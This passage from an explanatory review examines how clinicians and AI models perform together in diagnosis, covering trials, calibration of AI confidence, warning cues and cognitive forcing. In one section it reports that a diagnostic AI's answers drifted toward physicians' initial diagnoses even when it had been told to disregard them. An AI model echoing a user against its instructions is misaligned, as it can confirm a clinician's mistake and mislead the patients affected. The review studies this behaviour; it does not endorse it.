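| Physicians without AI | 74% | 75% |
| Physicians with AI | 76% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) |
| AI alone | 92% | 87% |

Everett and colleagues credit the new design for the improvement, because GPT-4 alone did no better than in the earlier trial. A stronger model is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, but the trials also differed in other ways. In the first, 5 of the 25 physicians with GPT-4 had never used an LLM, compared with 6 of the 70 physicians in the second who had never used generative AI. No one in the second trial used ordinary ChatGPT, so it did not directly compare the two designs.

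The 75% also comes from the first answers of the physicians who consulted the AI second. They then looked at the same case again, and some would have improved on a second look even without the AI. But a second look is unlikely to explain most of a seven-point gain.

Neither version of the new design produced complementarity. Physicians mostly caught up with the AI, and there is no sign that they added to its accuracy, though the difference between 85% and the AI's 87% could easily be due to chance. Among physicians who consulted the AI second, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

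One reason may be that the AI's answers also shifted toward the physicians'. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first and 3% of the time when the AI had. Sometimes the physician's answers influenced the AI even when it had been instructed to disregard them. A second opinion that repeats the first is of little use to a physician who is wrong, and it may make her more confident in her mistake. A hospital could avoid this by having the AI complete its analysis before it receives the physician's.

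### A trial with patients in Kenya

All of these results come from written cases, images or videos. Most of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed reported benefits from human–AI teams, but researchers usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) measured patients' outcomes. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without an LLM, GPT-4o. Clinical officers complete a three-year diploma and often see patients without a doctor nearby. GPT-4o read what the officer typed during the consultation and gave unprompted advice, with a red alert for possible serious mistakes. Officers could ignore the advice.

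In a review of 2,000 consultations, the odds that the recorded diagnosis was appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the LLM as without it, and the odds that the treatment plan was appropriate were 1.71 times as high. But treatment failed within 14 days in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the LLM group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group.

After adjustment for clinic and officer, the estimate slightly favoured the LLM, with an odds ratio of 0.77 and a confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The direction probably changed because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the LLM group and 401 in the comparison group, while another had 90 and 585. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more failure.

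Better diagnoses might not have led to better outcomes partly because few treatments failed anyway. Most patients had infections or fevers, and treatment failed for only about one in 50, with or without the LLM. The reviewers also judged the diagnoses from the officers' notes. The LLM made those notes more complete, which may have made some diagnoses look better supported than they were.

Fourteen days may also be too short to show some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope when examining an infant, a sign of a possible heart defect that a specialist then confirmed. She credits the tool with helping her and says the child would otherwise have gone home. Finding the defect could matter a great deal to him, but a child with a missed heart defect might seem no worse two weeks later.

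The officers also left much of the advice unused. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the LLM's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918. The officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. In 716 cases, the experts thought the officer's decision whether to follow the advice was not justified. Some officers may have known things about a patient that weren't in the record. Even so, this looks more like undertrust than automation bias, and it may have kept the team from benefiting as much as it could have.

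The trial can't show whether the officers and the LLM did better together than either would have alone, because no patients received care from the LLM alone. Such care would have been difficult to arrange, because the LLM had only the information that an officer had asked for, heard and typed.

### Whether the clinician makes it worse

In an August 2026 *JAMA* essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They say that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also outperforms the two together, so having a doctor correct the AI would probably make care worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready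 for some medical work by 2030, and perhaps for much of it.

They partly disagree with Robert Wachter, who expects physicians with AI to provide the best care and AI alone to be medicine's "economy class".

The first part of their argument has a good deal of support. Medical Economics describes several of the studies they cite. OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 internists who worked on 302 of them. Physician evaluators judged Google's AMIE better than physicians at taking a medical history from simulated patients. A Microsoft system made the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians in 56 difficult cases, although the physicians could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

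The second part relies heavily on the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, and the arithmetic supports it. In the interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), Emanuel gives the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. A doctor who overrules such an AI is more likely to introduce an error than to remove one. This example goes a step beyond the bottom of the table above. But the meta-analysis averages experiments in which people usually had the final say, so it doesn't prove that every team must do worse than a better AI. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the physicians came close to matching the AI.

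The harm errors do also matters to patients, not just how many there are. Suppose a clinician in the thousand cases adopts 70% of the AI's corrections and half of its wrong answers. She corrects 30 of the AI's errors and introduces 48 of her own, so the team is right 88.2% of the time, compared with 90% for the AI alone. If each error she corrects would have done twice as much harm as each one she introduces, patients are still better off with her involved. If the errors she introduces are the more harmful ones, the case for removing her is stronger than the accuracy figures suggest. Accuracy figures alone don't show which of these situations applies.

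The AMA objected on broader grounds. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). Delegates at the AMA's annual meeting had adopted a policy that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. Whyte is right that doctors do more than the tasks in these studies, but that doesn't refute the narrower claim that their review makes the results of some of those tasks worse.

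Most doctors side with the AMA. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a survey in which 99% of physicians wanted to keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. The survey measured what doctors would accept, not what would be best for patients. Both sides also have interests at stake, since the AMA represents doctors, Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI, and Neal Khosla runs an online primary care company.

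A stronger objection is that the evidence comes mainly from simulations. Southwick reports that the cardiologist Eric Topol called the essay's claim unproven for this reason. In a written case, a clinician has already decided what to ask, what to examine and what to leave out. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) concedes that such tests miss much of clinical practice, but compares them to licensing examinations, which also isolate reasoning and are taken seriously in medicine. Emanuel and his co-authors accept that AI needs more testing with real patients, and blame the shortage of trials partly on liability and payment rules that assume a doctor is in charge.

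Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, writes in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that decades of work on healthcare quality have shown that better performance on a measurable step doesn't necessarily help patients. He uses the example of the Kenyan trial, in which the LLM improved diagnoses and treatment plans without a clear effect on treatment failure.

This is a fair warning about tests that stop at the diagnosis, but the trial doesn't clearly support either side because it tested clinicians with AI, not AI alone. Emanuel could reply that the officers fully followed only a fifth of the red alerts, although most of the advice was sound, and that this is how people make a good AI less effective. Ranji could answer that nobody knows whether patients would have done better if the officers had followed the alerts.

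Emanuel's position on diagnosis from written information will probably get stronger over time. The trials of clinicians working with AI used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and much stronger models now exist. As models improve, it becomes harder for a clinician to add accuracy by overruling them. The case for clinicians is stronger where the AI lacks information that only they can collect.

### Dividing the work by task

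Some propose a middle position between a doctor who reviews everything and an AI that works alone. In the Hindustan Times article, Rajiva Gupta, a hospital consultant in India, calls for "graded autonomy", in which AI takes over low-risk administration first and clinical tasks only after local testing. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving AI only the parts of a job at which it is clearly better. The evidence for their suggestion is slight so far, since only three of their 106 experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, and the average gain in those three could have been due to chance.

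Four tasks show how the division might work.

Adjusting insulin doses is a good candidate for an AI that acts on its own within limits. In a randomised trial described in Medical Economics, patients with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under ordinary care. Requiring a doctor to approve each change would bring back some of the delay. Blood sugar readings also show fairly soon when a dose is wrong, and a cap on the dose limits the damage. UpDoc, which US regulators cleared in 2025, works this way. Clinicians set the targets and limits, and the system can withhold advice or tell a patient to seek help.

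Classifying a polyp is better suited to joint judgment, at least while endoscopists can tell right advice from wrong as well as the 21 in the experiment did. If a new AI were much more accurate, the same endoscopists working with it might do worse than the AI alone, so a hospital would need to repeat the comparison after each major update.

A patient with an unusual form of a disease may need a clinician to lead. Medical Economics reports that in a few recent studies physicians matched or exceeded AI, including on cases with atypical features. But nobody labels a case as atypical when the patient arrives. If the clinician has to recognise it first, she needs to know when to disagree with the AI, and the difficulty of knowing this is what makes complementarity hard in other cases too. If software sorts the cases, she won't see the atypical ones it misses.

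A frail patient might have to choose between an operation that might prolong her life and care that would let her stay at home. An AI may predict her chances of survival better than her surgeon can, but a more accurate prediction doesn't settle how much risk she is willing to take. The AMA's objection is strong in this case. The surgeon could leave the prediction to the AI and spend the time finding out what the patient wants.

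## Ways to bring trust into line with accuracy

Where a clinician has the final say, as the endoscopists did with polyps, the result depends on which advice she accepts. Many remedies for overtrust only make her more cautious about all advice, which isn't enough because she will then reject good advice too.

A good remedy lowers acceptance of wrong advice without lowering acceptance of right advice. Measuring only the response to wrong advice can make a harmful remedy look successful. In the thousand invented cases, q is the share of misleading answers that the clinician adopts, and p is the share of helpful corrections she adopts. Suppose a warning lowers q from 50% to 30%, so she keeps 12 more correct answers in the 60 cases where the AI's answer is misleading. If it also lowers p from 90% to 80%, she misses 16 more of the 160 helpful corrections, and the team gets four more cases wrong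 overall.

### A traffic light for each recommendation

After finding that 20 hours of AI training didn't protect physicians from planted errors, Qazi and colleagues tested a warning that changes from case to case. In their second trial, published as a preprint in June 2026, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors in three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured light.

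According to the trial's registration, Qazi and colleagues planned to base the light on the average of confidence ratings for the recommendation from three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1). The light would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

Averaging the three models' ratings can hide a low one. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80%. Ratings of 90%, 85% and 35% average 70%, so the light is red. But ratings of 100%, 100% and 45% average just under 82%, so the light is orange, as it would be if all three ratings were 95%.

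Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, physicians scored about 15 points higher on those cases. In the first trial, the planted errors had lowered physicians' scores by an average of 14.0 points across all six cases. The cues may therefore have recovered about half of such a loss, though the comparison is rough because the trials had different participants.

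However, the combined score doesn't show whether the cues pass the test. Half the recommendations in the trial were wrong, so a cue that made physicians distrust all of them could also have raised the average. The same cue might do harm in a hospital where one recommendation in 20 is wrong. The trial also can't separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy figure, because the same physicians saw both.

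### When the raters share the mistake

GPT-5.1 both generated the advice and helped to rate it. This may have mattered little in the trial, because the researchers had inserted the errors and GPT-5.1 had a fair chance of detecting them. In a hospital, the errors would come from GPT-5.1 itself, and a model that produces a wrong diagnosis will probably also rate it too highly.

The other two models can make up for this only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer. On questions with three wrong options, two models that are both wrong would agree a third of the time by chance. The pairs it tested agreed substantially more often, and accurate models agreed more than inaccurate ones. Buying the models from different companies may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that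 when LLMs judge other models' answers, judges from different providers share about as many errors as judges from one provider.

Agreement among AI models can be misleading because they often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test outside medicine, found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often went to a wrong one.

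*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) defines the "shared-error floor" as the share of questions on which every model gives the same wrong answer. No signal based on agreement can detect those errors. Suppose three models each miss 20% of the errors in ChatGPT's advice. If they miss errors independently, all three miss only 0.8% of the errors (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If half of the errors each model misses are common to all three, all three miss at least 10%.

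If a light turns red when an AI recommendation might be wrong, a doctor may be less careful with the errors it misses, because the lack of a warning reassures her. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and she normally catches 50 of them. The light turns red for 60 of the wrong recommendations and 90 of the 900 right ones. She studies the red cases closely and catches 54 of the 60 errors, but she relaxes on the rest and catches only 8 of the other 40, where she would have caught 20 without the light. She still catches 62 errors instead of 50. But if the red lights also lead her to reject 18 good recommendations she would otherwise have accepted, she makes more mistakes in total than before.

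### Showing the AI's own confidence

A simpler display shows how confident the AI is in its answer. This can help only if the confidence is accurate, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Engineers also call this calibration, but it is a property of the model and doesn't measure how much a doctor trusts it.

Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, wants hospitals to ask suppliers for evidence of this, such as the expected calibration error. To calculate it, an engineer sorts a model's answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a model gives 600 answers with 95% confidence and gets 90% of them right, and gives 400 with 70% confidence and gets 50% right. Its error is

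0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 11 percentage points.

A confidence display can help doctors find a model's wrong answers only if the model reports lower confidence in those answers than in its correct ones. A model that reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time has a calibration error of zero, but its display doesn't help doctors tell which answers are wrong.

Many models fall short of this. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes RadLE 2.0, a test that the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India released in July 2026. Sixteen models diagnosed 200 radiology cases, rated their confidence from 0 to 4, and could answer "I don't know". A high-confidence answer earned full points if it was right and lost the same number if it was wrong. "I don't know" scored zero.

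The maximum was 2,000 points, or ten per case. A model that answered every case with full confidence and got 120 right would score 1,200 − 800 = 400. If it answered "I don't know" on 60 of the 80 cases it would have got wrong, it would score 1,200 − 200 = 1,000 with the same 120 correct answers.

The radiologists scored 988.7 on a measure that took confidence into account, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of the models, nearly as high as the radiologists', but scored lower than Claude Fable 5 on this measure. Open-weight models and those built for medicine attempted almost every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence. Showing such a model's confidence would make doctors surer of its mistakes. Models change quickly, so a hospital would need to test the version it runs.

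High model confidence sometimes goes along with better decisions. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports a study in which ten readers diagnosed 100 chest imaging cases with an LLM's help. The odds that they handled its advice well were 3.82 times as high when the model was confident. But the model's confident answers may have been right more often, and right advice is easier to respond well to, so this doesn't show that a confidence display works. Explanations were again a problem, because better-written ones raised the odds that readers would accept a wrong suggestion by 71%.

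### Patients unlike those the AI learned from

A model's stated confidence matters most when a patient differs from those in the training data. Kelly argues that the model should then either stay as accurate or become less certain in proportion to the difference. Suppose an X-ray program trained on adults is right on 95% of adults' films but only 70% of children's. Its confidence should fall to about 70% on the children's films. If it stays at 95%, a doctor who relies on the displayed figure will trust the program too much when reading those films.

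Kelly expects accuracy and calibration to hold up for patient groups that make up a small part of the training data, but wants hospitals to check each group separately. An average over all patients could easily hide a problem in a group that makes up 3% of them.

An AI can also give a separate score for how familiar a case is. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) used a skin-lesion program that shows two scores from 0 to 100, one for the likelihood of melanoma and one for reliability. The program calculates reliability by comparing how its network processes the new image with how it processes similar training images. One image scored 98 for melanoma and 11 for reliability. The melanoma score alone would not have shown that this kind of image was unfamiliar to the program.

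### Telling users what the system can't do

Ventura and colleagues tested whether a better introduction to the program would bring people's trust closer to its real performance. They recruited 418 members of the British public, not clinicians, through an online panel and gave each person one of five introductions. One had no examples, one had examples of confident predictions, one had examples of unconfident predictions, one had both, and one had both plus a statement of the program's limits. The statement warned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same skin could greatly change the prediction. Each person then rated 15 predictions for trust and likely accuracy.

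Only the statement of limits affected calibration on individual cases, and the abstract describes this effect as reliable. The detailed results are weaker. Ventura and colleagues compared people's trust with six measures of the program's performance. After adjusting for background differences, they found a clear difference on three of the six measures between people who were told of the limits and people who saw no examples. When they compared people's estimates of accuracy instead of their trust, the difference was clear on four of the six. People who were told of the limits did not differ clearly from those who saw both kinds of example without the warning.

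Calibration didn't improve with practice over the 15 cases either, which is unsurprising because 15 cases are far too few to learn a program's accuracy. The set of predictions people happened to see accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their case-by-case trust was, and the introduction added about 3%.

The participants only gave ratings, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would have rejected more wrong advice. The warning was also hard to use, because knowing that brightness can cause a program to make errors doesn't help someone pick out the photographs where it has. A warning such as "This program often misses nodules behind the heart" is better, because the emergency doctor knows which part of the film to check and has no reason to doubt the rest.

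Other experiments on wording are more encouraging. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that such warnings reduced how much people adopted an AI's bias. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), clinicians and laypeople chose between medical and police help for people in mental health crises. The study compared prescriptive advice, which recommended an action, with descriptive advice, which only described the situation. According to *Just Following AI Orders*, an account of the same work, participants' choices showed no racial bias without advice, but they sent police to African American people more often when they received prescriptive advice from a biased algorithm. Their decisions were more likely to remain unbiased when the advice was descriptive.

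A sepsis program could follow this example by reporting that a patient's blood pressure has fallen and her lactate has risen, without adding "start antibiotics". But wording that helps clinicians resist wrong advice may also make them more likely to ignore correct advice, and an experiment about bias doesn't measure that loss.

### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing makes users think before they accept advice. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve the same purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. In their experiment, 199 paid online workers looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

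Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others used one of three forcing designs, which made them click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first. When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, participants followed its suggestion 64% of the time without forcing and 48% with forcing. None of the three designs, including answering first, was clearly better than the others.

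Forcing still didn't make people more accurate overall. They found the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. They did much better when the AI was wrong, but the averages imply that their accuracy when it was right fell from about 72% to 67%, which offset nearly all the gain.

A small experiment with specialists had a similar result. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start, and eight recorded their own first. The table gives the radiologists' accuracy on the findings where experts are least likely to disagree, next to the figures for the food task:

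| | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Food task, advice shown at once | about 72% | 8% |
| Food task, with forcing | about 67% | 27% |
| Dog X-rays, advice shown at once | 96% | 62% |
| Dog X-rays, own answer first | 94% | 66% |

Answering first raised the radiologists' accuracy by four points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by two when the AI was right. If those figures hold generally, the two effects cancel out with an AI that is right two-thirds of the time, and answering first lowers overall accuracy with any better one. This AI was right on 94% of all findings, so the figures suggest that answering first would lower overall accuracy with it, though the differences are small enough to be chance.

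The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output hardly used it. They changed 70 of 10,560 assessments, and only about 5% of those where the AI disagreed with them. They also found the AI less useful than the other group did, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Those who saw the AI's output from the start relied on it mainly for findings that weren't urgent. When the AI flagged a critical finding, the two groups reported it about equally often (67% and 65%), so the radiologists may already have been thinking for themselves about critical findings.

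Evidence from human medicine is also mixed. Xu and colleagues found that physicians who read the AI's reasons first deferred to it more, but in the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first scored slightly lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI in that trial could see the physicians' answers, and The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that its recommended next steps completely matched the physician's in 52% of cases when the physician had answered first, compared with 24% when the AI had. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment on judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

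Forcing clinicians to read first can also take more time. The veterinary radiologists took about as long either way, though their speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference. In lung scans, *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment* found that reading first and then consulting AI lengthened reading times, while reading with the AI's marks in view shortened them. Two of the studies it reviewed compared the orders directly, and sensitivity was about two percentage points higher when radiologists read first. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* also describes reading first as slower, with slightly better results. The gain may justify a few extra minutes when the disease is lung cancer, but a department that is already behind may not have the time.

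People also tend to dislike designs that reduce overreliance. In the food task, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. If a hospital imposes a 30-second wait on every film, its doctors may use the time to answer messages. It would make more sense to reserve forcing for the films on which the AI is known to do badly, where doctors would lose fewer correct suggestions.

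### Training with deliberate mistakes

A lecture on automation bias is cheap, but there is little evidence that it works. Neither trial by Qazi and colleagues could measure the effect of AI training, because every participant had received it. Hayden and colleagues likewise gave their lecture to all the medical students in their study, so its effect could not be measured either.

Doctors might learn more by practising with wrong advice. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations in which the AI is deliberately wrong, along with a pause whenever its advice conflicts with what the doctor finds at the bedside. In a simulation, doctors who follow a convincing mistake can find out soon afterwards, which seldom happens in daily work. The proposal still needs a trial.

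Hospitals could also plant cases with AI errors in ordinary work, much as airport security projects images of fake weapons onto luggage scans to keep screeners alert. A radiology department could mix in old films with a known diagnosis, give some of them wrong AI marks, and reveal the answer as soon as the doctor has signed. No patient would be at risk, because the films are old. Suppose the program errs in 5 of every 1,000 cases and the hospital adds 20 planted errors. Doctors would then meet 25 errors in 1,020 cases, or about one in 41 instead of one in 200. Radiologists miss fewer cancers when cancer is more common, so they might also miss fewer AI errors when those are more common, but nobody seems to have shown this with planted errors in a working hospital.

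Planted cases can also be used to measure p and q. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) describes a research version with much of what that measurement needs. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest films four times, once without AI and three times with fake AI results. Those results were wrong on 12 films, with eight false alarms and four misses. The reading without AI shows which mistakes the radiologists make on their own, and the other 78 films show whether they still accept good advice.

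Twelve planted errors are too few to judge one doctor. If she accepts six of them, her true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 79%. Twenty doctors with 12 each would give 240 results, enough to estimate the department's acceptance rate to within about six points. A hospital could therefore find out fairly quickly whether a new display helps its staff as a group, but it should be slow to discipline anyone over one month's poor results.

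### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI to design it so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it (which the Act calls automation bias), and override or stop it. These duties do not yet apply to makers of AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. The Act as passed in 2024 applies them from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as August 2028.

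The first trial with AI-trained physicians suggests that awareness is a weak standard. Other parts of the Act require makers to measure the AI system itself. Kelly explains that Article 15 requires them to declare its accuracy, and Article 72 requires them to monitor its performance in use. A maker could meet both requirements without knowing whether doctors reject any of the system's mistakes.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued revised guidance on clinical decision support in January 2026. Under a 2016 law, some software for clinicians doesn't count as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The guidance recommends that makers describe in plain language what the software is for, what information it uses, how it reaches its recommendations, and what data and testing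 support it. Software that analyses medical images can't use this exemption, so the emergency department's X-ray program counts as a device even if its maker explains it well.

The FDA's condition concerns whether a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation, not whether she does or whether it helps. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. The doctors who used CORA could open every source but still followed some of its wrong answers.

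Neither rule requires anyone to measure trust calibration. Kelly proposes a stricter check on the AI. A hospital would record the model's calibration error when it starts using the system, and would investigate, retrain or suspend the model if the error clearly increased. But this would still test only the model's confidence without measuring the clinician's trust.

A hospital could close this gap in its contracts by also asking for the rates at which clinicians accept right and wrong recommendations. The FDA already lets makers of AI devices plan future updates if they state how they will test each change and what result it must achieve. If those tests measured both rates, an update that made wrong advice more persuasive could fail even if it made the AI slightly more accurate.
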